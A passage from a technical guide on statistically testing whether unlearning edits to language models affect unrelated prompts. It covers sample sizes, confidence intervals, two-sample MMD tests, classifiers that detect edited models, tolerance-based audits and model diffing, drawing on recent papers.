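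The tester should set the margin before seeing the results. A tester who sees an interval from −2.7 to +0.3 and then decides that three points is negligible has not run a valid test. The number of prompts should also be fixed in advance. Adding prompts in batches until the interval fits inside the margin gives the model many chances to pass by luck, which can raise the real error rate well above 5%.

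### How many prompts a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. It takes a simple form when each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question. Score each question −1 if the edit turned a right answer wrong, +1 if it turned a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. If a share *f* of the questions flips and the average score is δ, the scores have variance *f* − δ². To detect a change of size δ at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of success (the test's power), the tester needs

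*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*f* − δ²) / δ².

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate, split between the two directions, and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a drop of three percentage points when 15% of answers flip, δ is 0.03 and *f* is 0.15, so

*n* = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,300 questions.

To show that the change is within a margin Δ, when the true change is zero, the formula is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × *f* / Δ².

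The first number belongs to a one-sided error rate of 5%. The second is 1.28 instead of 0.84 because the result has to pass two tests, so each may fail only 10% of the time if both are to succeed 80% of the time. With a margin of two points and 5% of answers flipping, *n* = 8.56 × 0.05 / 0.0004, or about 1,070 questions. The requirement grows quickly under less favourable assumptions:

| Aim, at 80% power | Answers that flip | True change in accuracy | Questions needed |
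|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 3-point drop | 5% | −3 points | 430 |
| Detect a 3-point drop | 15% | −3 points | 1,300 |
| Show a change within 2 points | 5% | None | 1,070 |
| Show a change within 2 points | 15% | None | 3,210 |
| Show a change within 2 points | 5% | −1 point | 3,090 |
| Show a change within 1 point | 5% | None | 4,280 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions the tester needs. If the margin is two points and the edit lowers accuracy by one, the true drop is only one point from the limit, and the tester needs nearly three times as many questions as for an edit that leaves accuracy unchanged.

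These numbers would be higher still if the tester didn't pair the two models' answers question by question. At about 80% accuracy, detecting a three-point drop takes about 2,900 questions per model if each model gets its own random set, instead of 1,300 shared ones. Questions tend to be easy or hard for both models, so much of the variation cancels when they answer the same ones. Miller therefore recommends pairing wherever feasible. If the two models' scores vary equally, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of their difference. An edited model's scores usually correlate much more strongly with its baseline's. At 80% accuracy and 5% flips, the correlation is about 0.84 and pairing removes 84% of the variance.

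A claim about changed answers needs similar numbers of prompts. To show that an edit changes fewer than 2% of off-target answers, 149 prompts are enough if none of the answers changes. But an edit with a true rate of 1%, half that limit, would show no changes on 149 prompts only 22% of the time. A test that allows a few changes can pass such an edit more often, but needs nearly 1,000 prompts to pass it 80% of the time.

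These figures apply separately to each ring of off-target prompts that the tester makes a claim about. A tester making claims about four rings needs a separate sample for each. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a harmless edit has only about a 41% chance of passing all four. The tester can either raise the power in each ring or make the formal claim about one or two rings and only describe the results for the others.

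### Error bars in small tests

The formulas above rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average over a large sample of questions approximately follows a bell curve. The usual 95% error bars for a proportion rely on the same theorem. They extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed proportion *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When no answer changes, *p* and its standard error are both 0, so the error bars have zero width, as if 20 unchanged answers had proved that the edit never changes any. Medical researchers have faced the same problem with side effects that no patient had, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximations do not work in that case. If the edit really changes 5% of answers, a test with 20 prompts will show no change 36% of the time, and its error bars will then miss the true rate.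 As a result, the 95% intervals contain the true rate only about 64% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions to measure how often different kinds of interval contain the true accuracy. For each test size, they drew 100 true accuracies uniformly from 0 to 1 and generated 200 sets of answers for each accuracy. The usual error bars were too narrow in the smaller tests, and even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also performed poorly.

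Two alternatives came close to the advertised 95%. One is the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead of from the observed rate. The other is a Bayesian interval with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the exact probabilities, as the calculation at the start of this section did. It reaches at least 95% by design, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. For one changed answer in 20, the four methods give the following two-sided intervals:

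| Method | 95% interval for the share of changed answers |
|---|---|
| Usual error bars | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% |

The first interval includes impossible negative rates and stops far too low. The other three nearly agree, so the choice among them matters much less than avoiding the first. (Their upper ends are above the 22% given earlier because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.)

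Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, the kind a selectivity test makes. With few questions, none of the non-Bayesian intervals they tried reached the advertised coverage. Their Bayesian method, which accounts for the accuracy of both models and the correlation between them, did reach it. They have released a small Python library for these calculations. The simulated accuracies followed the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which favours that method, but when they repeated the experiments with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. The case against the usual error bars is stronger for selectivity tests than the average over all accuracies suggests, because the rate of off-target change is often close to zero, where those error bars are least reliable.

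Miller recommends error bars based on the central limit theorem. Bowyer and colleagues disagree only for small tests and accept the method for tests with thousands of questions. Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions.

### Prompts that stand or fall together

All the limits so far assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts in off-target sets often aren't. A tester may write five wordings of each question, or take several questions from one encyclopedia article. If an edit removes a fact from the model, it will probably change the answers to all five wordings.

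Suppose a tester asks about 20 facts in five wordings each and finds no change in any of the 100 answers. If the results for different wordings were independent, the upper limit on the rate of change would be 3.0%. If the wordings of a fact always change together, the test has only 20 independent observations and the limit is 14%. The appropriate limit is usually between these two values. For groups of *m* prompts with a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the variance of an average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so 100 prompts give about as much information as 33 independent ones.

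Miller shows how to calculate the standard error without knowing the correlation. To compare two models, the tester takes the score difference on each question, subtracts the average difference, and adds up the results within each group. The tester then squares these group totals, adds the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of questions to get the clustered standard error. This error is larger when a group's answers change together, because flips in the same direction add up before the squaring.

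The correction can be large. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | How the questions are grouped | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | By passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | By passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 |

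On DROP, the clustered standard error is about three times the ordinary one. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the benchmark's 9,622 questions, on 588 passages, give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. These figures are for a single model's accuracy. Clustering could matter less when comparing a baseline with its edited version, because pairing their results removes variation in how hard the passages are. It could matter more if the edit damages whole subjects at a time.

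Clustered standard errors also rely on the central limit theorem, so their accuracy depends on the number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these errors were too small when there were few questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave correct coverage at every sample size. A simpler remedy for a small selectivity test is to treat each fact as one observation and count it as changed if the answer to any of its wordings changed. The limits in the first table then apply to facts.

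### More answers per prompt

When the models sample tokens at random, a tester can average over several answers to each prompt. This reduces the noise, but it cannot show how the edit affects prompts outside the test.

Miller separates two sources of variance: differences between questions, and random variation in the answers to one question. With *K* answers per question, the variance of the average score over *n* questions is

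(variance between questions + variance within questions / *K*) / *n*.

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second term, the variance within questions. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

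The same ceiling limits comparisons between two models. Suppose both models' chances of success are spread in this way, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. By Miller's formula, a test with 198 questions and one answer from each model can then detect a difference of 12.9 percentage points at 80% power. Ten answers from each model lower this to 6.8 points. An unlimited number would lower it only to 5.7 points, while ten times as many questions with one answer each would lower it to 4.1. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 for the first two figures, because the paper puts the variance of the difference between the models' chances of success at 1/9 instead of 1/12.)

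A small sample of prompts can miss rare damage, even if each prompt is asked many times. Suppose an edit ruins the answers to 5% of off-target prompts and doesn't affect the rest. A test with 20 prompts has a 36% chance of including none of the ruined ones. Asking each prompt 100 times produces 2,000 answers, but the chance of missing the damage is still 36%. Entering 0 changes out of 2,000 into the formula for the upper limit gives 0.15%, but the correct upper limit on the share of affected prompts is about 14%.

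Multiple-choice questions can be scored by the probability the model gives the right option, without sampling, because the average score over many sampled answers would approach that probability. Setting the temperature to 0 also removes the random variation, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. It rounds each probability to a right or wrong answer, which raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4 in one of Miller's examples. In a selectivity test, an edit that lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.51 to 0.49 then counts as a change from right to wrong. A temperature of 0 suits claims about the model's most likely answers, but it does not make a small sample more informative about other prompts.

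### Which prompts the result covers

An upper limit of 3% is meaningful only for a specified population of prompts. Miller treats a test's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen collection, and every formula in this section depends on the same assumption. If a tester makes up 100 prompts, they aren't random draws from any such collection. They may resemble one another, avoid awkward subjects, or reflect the tester's idea of where damage might be. The result holds for those 100 prompts, and no calculation extends it to off-target prompts in general.

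Hand-picked prompts can still be good evidence. If someone who knows the edit well chooses the 20 prompts most likely to reveal a failure and none does, that may be more reassuring than finding no failures on 20 random prompts. How much more is a matter of judgement, and expressing it as a percentage would hide that.

To support a claim about how often the edited model changes on off-target prompts, the tester needs to draw the sample from a defined pool with a random number generator. The pool could be a log of users' requests with the on-target ones removed, or several thousand questions produced by a fixed rule for each ring. The tester should claim a rate only for that pool, because a limit on the rate for English requests logged in March is weak evidence about requests involving code or Hindi.

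A random draw from a log weights each request by how often users make it, while a random draw from a list of topics gives rare and popular topics equal weight. Both methods give legitimate rates, but the rates may differ widely for the same edit, so the report has to state which one it gives.

### Rare and severe failures

Even a large random sample can mislead if the tester reports only an average. Suppose a judge gives the baseline 8 out of 10 on each of 1,000 everyday prompts. The edited model gets the same grade on 990 of them and a 1 on the other ten, where it repeats a single word. Its average is 7.93, which would satisfy almost any margin for average quality. At that failure rate, though, a service with a million such requests a day would return gibberish about 10,000 times a day.

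Counting severe failures separately solves part of the problem. Before the test, the tester defines what counts as severe, for example gibberish, empty answers and refusals of harmless requests, and sets a much smaller margin for these failures than for ordinary changes. Under the formula for zero counts, the tester needs 2,995 prompts with no severe failures to show that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 causes one.

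Even a random sample of 3,000 prompts can miss failures tied to an unusual trigger. The RMU edit of the Challenger facts broke down on the capitalised name. If one everyday prompt in 10,000 contains that name, a sample of this size has only about a one-in-four chance of including it. The sample would probably miss the problem, though it would correctly show that users would rarely meet it.

### What small samples are good for

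A few dozen prompts are enough to catch severe damage, but they can miss small losses. The first Challenger edit with gradient difference lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 86% to 64%, so the model lost at least 22 of every 86 answers it had got right. If a tester drew 20 questions at random from those the baseline had answered correctly, the edited model would have at most a 0.3% chance of getting them all right. With the NPO edit, which lowered accuracy by one point, that chance could be as high as 79%.

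Small tests are a sensible first step. They take minutes, and an edit that fails one doesn't need a larger test. A person can read 20 pairs of answers in full, and may notice a repeated word or a change of tone that the chosen score doesn't measure.

A pilot can also supply numbers for planning the main test, especially the share of answers that flip, but 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. One flip in 20 suggests a rate of 5%, and at that rate the main test would need 1,070 questions to show that accuracy changed by less than two points. One flip in 20 does not rule out a true rate of 15%, which would require 3,210 questions. It is safer to run a pilot of about 100 prompts and plan for a rate somewhat higher than the one observed. If the tester changes the prompts, the scoring or the margin after seeing the pilot results, the main test should use new prompts, because those changes were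 based on the old ones.

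## Testing whether the two models can be told apart on unrelated prompts

Accuracy and flips measure changes that the tester chose beforehand, but an edit can also change answers in ways nobody thought of. For example, the edited model may still give the right date for Caesar's assassination but write shorter sentences, or start more of its answers with a warning. A two-sample test can detect such changes without the tester specifying them first. The tester collects answers from both models to the same off-target prompts, then checks whether any procedure can identify which model wrote each answer. If a procedure does this better than chance, the models differ on those prompts.

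### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of this kind for people who use an open model through a hosting company and can't see whether the company runs the original weights. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in a fixed set, the two models give each possible answer with the same probability, and the alternative is that these probabilities differ on at least one prompt. In a selectivity test, the two models are the baseline and the unlearned model.

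The test needs a score for how alike two answers to the same prompt are. It then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = average likeness of two baseline answers + average likeness of two unlearned answers − 2 × average likeness of a baseline answer and an unlearned one

If the two models are the same, answers from different models are as alike as answers from one model, so the MMD is zero apart from sampling error. If the similarity score is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the MMD is exactly twice the net change used earlier to compare repeated answers.

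Long answers almost never match exactly, so in a small sample that score would be 0 for nearly every pair. Gao and colleagues got better results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token, which they call the Hamming kernel. With this score, a test could run as follows:

1. Draw ten answers to each of 25 off-target prompts from each model, and calculate the MMD.
2. Pool the two models' answers to each prompt and relabel them at random, ten as the baseline's and ten as the unlearned model's. Calculate the MMD again with these false labels.
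3. Repeat the second step a thousand times.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if fewer than 5% of the relabelled sets have an MMD at least as large as the real one.

This is a permutation test. If the models are the same, the labels are arbitrary, and the real MMD has only about a 5% chance of being among the largest 5% of the relabelled values. For their main results, Gao and colleagues replaced the relabelling with fresh pairs of samples from the reference model, which requires many more answers but can detect more differences. They found the same trends with permutations.

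They asked models to continue short excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages, and tried to detect compressed weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that make a model's text traceable). With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. It varied widely between models, as these percentages of tests that reported a difference show:

| Model | Weights cut to 4 bits | Weights cut to 8 bits | Watermark | No change |
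|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93 | 79 | 100 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100 | 8 | 62 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 30 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12 | 6 | 43 | 6 |

The last column is the false-alarm rate, which is how often the test found a difference where none existed. On Llama-3.1 8B, the test detected 8-bit compression barely more often than that. Passing a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that an edit changed nothing.

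The MMD with a Hamming kernel also misses some differences, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the baseline outputs "red apple" and "green pear" equally often, while the edited model outputs "red pear" and "green apple" equally often. Each word is as common as before in its position, so the MMD is zero, even though the two models never give the same answer. Other kernels can in principle detect any difference, but they need larger samples.

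In an experiment that resembles unlearning, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, using a low learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 steps), the test detected the change on the Wikipedia prompts more than half the time. They suggest that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text, and that this may matter for unlearning. Even a well-aimed edit is therefore likely to cause some detectable change on unrelated prompts.

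### Training a classifier to recognise the edited model

Another way to tell the models apart is to train a classifier, a separate model that reads an answer and predicts which of the two models wrote it. The tester splits the prompts into two groups, trains the classifier on both models' answers to one group, and scores it on answers to the other. All answers to a prompt must stay in the same group, or the classifier may be scored on near-copies of answers from its training data. With equal numbers of answers from each model, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

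The classifier and the kernel test are good at detecting different kinds of change. A classifier scored on new prompts can use only signs that recur across prompts, such as a stock phrase or broken sentences. If the edit put a different factual error in each answer, the classifier might find no pattern. The kernel test compares answers to the same prompt, so it could detect each error, but it may miss a slight change of style spread over thousands of prompts.

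In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise models that had unlearned the hazardous biology and computer security covered by WMDP. They edited each of four models separately with RMU and NPO. Each text classifier was trained on answers to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions, then tested on answers to 355 new questions from each set and 355 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general chat requests not used in training.

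They also trained classifiers on pre-logit activations, the last-layer values the model uses to calculate the probability of each next token. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on answers to off-target questions and the loss in MMLU accuracy that each edit caused. Detection figures are percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

| Edit | MMLU accuracy lost (points) | Text, MMLU | Text, UltraChat | Activations, MMLU | Activations, UltraChat |
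|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 1.0 | 54 | 50 | 99 | 99 |
| RMU, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 79 | 68 | 100 | 99 |
| RMU, Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4 | 77 | 65 | 98 | 99 |
| RMU, Yi-34B | 1.7 | 96 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO, Zephyr-7B | 10.5 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| NPO, Qwen2.5-14B | 5.5 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| NPO, Yi-34B | 30.8 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

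The text classifiers recognised all four NPO-edited models almost every time, which is unsurprising because NPO had badly damaged their answers. The edited Zephyr model answered a question about economic growth with "Solution: The, and, in a,", and the edited Yi model wrote strings of placeholder tokens. A person would have noticed the damage after reading a few answers. In the Challenger experiment, NPO lowered the general knowledge score by only one point, so the classifiers' success here probably reflects these particular edits more than NPO in general.

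RMU left most off-target answers readable, and the text classifiers had more trouble with them, doing little better than guessing for Zephyr. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to recognise, but when the classifiers see only text, the evidence comes mainly from Yi, the largest model. Qwen has nearly twice as many parameters as Llama and was slightly harder to recognise. The four models also come from different developers and needed different RMU settings, so size may not explain the differences between them.

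MMLU's few questions on subjects close to the target may have made detection easier, but they can't explain an accuracy of 96%. The UltraChat results are better evidence about unrelated prompts because the classifier was never trained on answers to such requests.

### A classifier trained only on target answers

The RMU-edited models often wrote gibberish on target questions. If a little of it also appeared in off-target answers, a classifier that had learned to spot it should work on those answers too. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers only on answers to WMDP questions.

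These classifiers still recognised RMU on new WMDP questions, with accuracies from 92% to 97%. On MMLU, however, accuracy fell to 52% for Zephyr and Llama, 54% for Qwen and 61% for Yi, and on UltraChat it was between 52% and 59%. The pattern that identifies RMU in answers to targeted prompts is therefore mostly absent from answers to unrelated ones, which is some evidence that RMU is selective. But the classifiers trained on both kinds of answer did much better on unrelated prompts for three of the four models, so in those models RMU also left a different, subtler pattern in unrelated answers.

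For a selectivity test, it is more useful to train the classifier only on off-target answers. When Chen and colleagues did this with MMLU answers, accuracy on new MMLU questions was 53% for Zephyr, 80% for Llama, 76% for Qwen and 99% for Yi, about as good as with the mixed training. The tester therefore needs no on-target answers to find off-target changes. Leaving them out also makes the result easier to interpret, because the classifier learns only from off-target text.

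Classifiers trained only on WMDP answers still recognised NPO-edited models at least 97% of the time on unrelated prompts from MMLU and UltraChat, because the models' answers were broken in much the same way on all three datasets.

The study lacks a sham edit, so the classifiers may have detected the effects of any further training, not specifically unlearning. This doesn't weaken the evidence that off-target answers changed, but it remains unclear whether unlearning itself caused the change.

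### Detection is not a measure of harm

If a test can reliably distinguish the two models on off-target prompts, the claim that their outputs on those prompts are identical is false, but the weaker claims about selectivity may still be true.

How easily a classifier can tell the two models apart is a poor measure of how much unlearning damaged the edited one. RMU lowered Yi's MMLU accuracy by 1.7 points and Llama's by 3.7, yet the text classifier recognised Yi's answers far more often. A classifier could detect an edited model perfectly from a harmless habit, such as beginning every answer with the same word. Damage that affects one answer in 50 would raise a classifier's accuracy from 50% to only 51%, even if it recognised every damaged answer.

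High accuracy doesn't require large changes either, since a small change to each token adds up over a long answer. Suppose an edit gives every token a 2.5% chance of being one that the baseline would never write at that point. An answer of 100 tokens then has a 92% chance of containing at least one such token. An ideal classifier would attribute those answers to the edited model and all others to the baseline, and would be right 96% of the time, the same rate as for Yi on MMLU.

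If a classifier correctly identifies which model wrote an answer with probability *a*, the total variation distance between the two models' answer distributions is at least 2*a* − 1. For Yi on MMLU, this lower limit is 0.92. The measure treats each complete answer as a single outcome, so two wordings of the same recipe count as entirely different.

The MMD has a similar limitation. Gao and colleagues compared it with accuracy on programming tasks for several hosted and compressed versions of the same models. Differences in accuracy explained about 39% of the variation in MMD (*R*² = 0.392). In one pair, both versions failed most of the tasks, but one wrote plausible code with mistakes while the other produced strings like "simulation!!!!". The MMD between them was large even though their accuracy was similar, but it could not show which version was worse.

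### What a failed detection leaves open

Even if one classifier does no better than chance at telling the two models apart, another might succeed with different training data or different information about the models. The clearest case is RMU on Zephyr, where detection was at or near chance from text but about 99% from activations.

The model calculates its next-token probabilities directly from the activations, so a consistent shift in the activations will almost always shift the probabilities too. That second shift may be small. On MMLU prompts, the average probability of Zephyr's most likely next token fell from 0.406 to 0.391 after RMU, a change that a user who sees only text might never notice. With NPO, it rose to 0.872 instead.

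How easy an edit appears to detect also depends on the classifier. Chen and colleagues tried four language models as the part of the text classifier that processes the answers. For the RMU-edited Yi on UltraChat, accuracy was 87% with LLM2Vec, their usual choice, but 69% with BERT, 62% with GPT-2 and 60% with T5. Simpler checks can fail to detect the edit at all. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure how predictable 3,000 of Yi's MMLU answers were, the results looked the same before and after RMU.

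Accuracy close to 50% can also be statistically significant if the test is large enough. A classifier that is right 54% of the time needs about 960 independent test answers to have an 80% chance of scoring significantly above 50% at the 5% level, and one that is right 51% of the time needs about 15,400. In the Zephyr test, one answer from each model to each of 355 questions would give 710 answers. Guessing on 710 answers would usually score between 46% and 54%, so the MMLU result is at the edge of what guessing would produce.

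Because the aim is to tell models apart rather than single answers, the tester can also pool the verdicts on many answers from the same model. If a classifier is right about 65% of single answers and its errors are independent, the majority verdict on 25 answers will be right 94% of the time. Chen and colleagues pooled differently, counting a question as correct if the classifier was right about any of three sampled answers. That rule inflates the score, since someone guessing independently on each answer would score about 88%.

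### Why an exact test rejects almost any edit

With enough data, a good two-sample test will detect even a tiny difference of the kind it measures. Almost every edit makes some difference, so the result depends largely on how many answers the tester collects. A developer could therefore get a model to pass by collecting few answers, even if a critic could make it fail by collecting more.

Gao and colleagues compared models running at 32-bit precision with the same models at 16 bits, the precision at which most people run them. This difference is too small to matter. The Hamming test seldom detected it, but some of the other tests did every time once the samples were large enough, which shows that an exact test can reject even a change in rounding.

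When they audited commercial services, they allowed for this by failing a service only if its answers differed significantly from the model's answers at each precision, and 11 of 31 failed. A tester could likewise accept several references, such as the baseline at both precisions. But this helps only if the edited model happens to match one of them, and an edit usually changes a model in ways that the references don't capture. It is more practical to test whether the difference from the baseline exceeds a tolerance.

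### Tests with a tolerance

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a tolerance into the null hypothesis. Their test requires a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two models' score distributions is at most ε, a tolerance the tester sets.

The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis, starting with a stake of 1. For each prompt, let *b* be the score of the baseline's answer and *b*′ the score of the other model's. A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. It has trained only on earlier prompts, so it can't adapt to the answers it is betting on. The test then multiplies the stake by

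[1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)] / *e*^ε.

The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) that any permitted φ can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds *e*^ε, so the stake can't grow on average. The tester rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

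This guarantee holds no matter how often the tester checks the stake, so the tester may stop or add prompts at any point, unlike in an ordinary test.

Suppose a judge scores each off-target answer 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and φ is 0.25 for good answers and −0.25 for bad ones. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 when only the baseline answers well, by 0.5 when only the edited model does, and by 1 when both do equally well. It is then divided by *e*^ε after each prompt. With ε = 0.01, the test allows a net loss of two good answers per 100. If the edit turns 10% of answers from good to bad and improves none, the stake reaches 20 after about 100 prompts. If it spoils 3%, just above the allowed loss, this takes about 1,400 prompts.

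Richter and colleagues tried the test on five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each further trained on a different group of tasks with no intended connection to toxicity. They set a strict tolerance of 0.0038, which was how far the original model moved when they changed only its sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five trained models every time. It detected a model less often as they raised the tolerance towards that model's actual distance from the original.

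They set the tolerance for a translation test in a similar way, using the difference between Llama-3's translations with and without worked examples in the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama-3 from Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, in nearly all runs after only 100 samples. A selectivity test could use the distance produced by a sham edit as its tolerance, but this would be far too large if the sham edit damaged the model.

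However, the test's null hypothesis is that the change lies within the tolerance, so it assumes the selectivity that the tester wants to show. A tester who runs ten prompts will almost certainly fail to reject that hypothesis. A rejection can reveal a change beyond the tolerance, but a failure to reject doesn't prove that the edit is selective. To support the claim that a change is negligible, the tester still needs an equivalence test.

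The scores also limit what the test can find. Gains and losses can cancel out, as they do in accuracy, and a toxicity score could miss that a model had become much worse at arithmetic. Richter and colleagues add that the test isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as a failure that only a rare phrase triggers.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the target

The baseline is not the only possible reference. In Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, the comparison is with a retrained model that never saw the forget set. Their measure is called FADE, short for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence. If *R*(*x*) is the probability that the retrained model writes the answer *x*, and *U*(*x*) is the unlearned model's probability for the same answer, then

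FADE = average of ln[*R*(*x*)/*U*(*x*)] over answers from the retrained model + average of ln[*U*(*x*)/*R*(*x*)] over answers from the unlearned model.

This is the KL divergence between the two models' whole answers, summed over both directions. Cho and colleagues estimated it from 100 sampled answers per question.

Five unlearning methods were tested on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The yardstick was the FADE between retrained models that differed only in random aspects of training. None of the five methods came close to that level, and with gradient ascent and gradient difference, FADE increased as unlearning went on.

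One question was about the profession of an invented author's father. The retrained models had never seen the answer, so they made plausible guesses, such as dermatologist or photographer. Three of them gave "a dermatologist" probabilities of about 5%, 3% and 0.06%. After NPO, the edited model gave it a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. The edited model had lost the original answer, but it had also stopped making the guesses that a model that had never seen the answer would make.

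These language-model results concern the forget set, so they provide little evidence about selectivity. Cho and colleagues propose using FADE on retained data as well. *TILDE* (2026), a later study of image generators, also reports FADE but uses a separate accuracy score to measure damage to related subjects, such as Impressionism after Van Gogh is removed.

For distant off-target prompts, a tester could calculate FADE without retraining by using the baseline in place of the retrained model. Half of the answers would come from the unlearned model, so the measure would also detect rambling that teacher forcing on the baseline's answers can miss.

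FADE has no upper limit, so one prompt with ruined output could outweigh hundreds of unchanged ones in an average. After gradient ascent, the negative log probability of "a dermatologist" was 1,728, compared with 24 after NPO. The median and the largest values would show whether a few prompts had dominated the average. FADE also grows with answer length, so comparisons between rings of prompts should use answers of similar length or divide by the number of tokens.

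## Searching for side effects that no prompt set anticipated

A random sample of everyday prompts can show that an edit rarely changes answers, but it will probably miss a failure that only an unusual prompt triggers. A tester has to search for such failures by trying prompts that seem likely to expose damage and following up on the ones that do.

Testers use a search to find out whether a change exists at all, and a sample to estimate how common it is in a defined pool of prompts. One confirmed failure is enough to disprove the claim that an edit left everything else alone, however the tester found it. But the share of failures among the prompts a search turns up is not a failure rate, since the tester kept those prompts because they failed. If a search finds nothing, the result is convincing only to the extent that the same method has reliably found known damage.

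Researchers call the search for systematic differences between two models "model diffing". The main reason for doing it, given in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), is that a fixed evaluation can detect only what its designers set out to measure.

### Describing the difference in words

A classifier can show that two models write differently without showing how. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use one language model to describe the difference in plain English and another to check the description. The method has five steps:

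1. Sort the prompts into groups on similar subjects.
2. Give every prompt to both models, with the same settings.
3. For each group, show a strong language model 20 answers from each model and ask it to describe, in at most 100 words, how their content differs. This description is the hypothesis.
4. Show a second language model, the judge, the hypothesis and one new answer from the same group, without revealing which model wrote it. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the baseline. Repeat this with equal numbers of answers from each model.
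5. Keep the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

Steps 3 and 4 use different prompts, so a hypothesis that merely fits the first 20 answers from each model should fail.

Pope and colleagues measure the separation with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen new answer from the baseline a higher score than one from the other model, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

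Without a correction, testing 135 useless hypotheses at the 5% level would produce about seven false discoveries. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the *M* hypotheses by p-value, smallest first, and finds the last one whose p-value is at most 0.05 × rank/*M*. It accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. With 50 hypotheses, a single discovery needs a p-value of 0.001 or less, but ten can pass together if the tenth is at most 0.01. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false.

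The method was tested on known differences by comparing a Gemini model with a copy told to answer as a person with a particular trait, such as being Hindu or supporting gun rights. The test covered 36 traits, with four runs for each, using prompts about the other 35 traits. In every run, at least one hypothesis named the hidden trait, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis. The differences were large, with an average AUC of 0.94, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method finds subtle ones.

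### One edit, three sets of prompts

Pope and colleagues then applied the method to a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter. They used three existing prompt collections and ran the whole procedure three times.

| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Validated, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Persona: statements about values and personality | 135 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 0.7 |
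| BOLD: openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 10.0 |

A tester who used only the first two collections would have concluded that the edit was selective. On BOLD, where a typical prompt is "John Zaremba was an American actor most", the unlearned model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing words, or gave vague or false details. None of the BOLD hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The edit targeted the names and facts of a fictional world but damaged the model's completions about real people and institutions.

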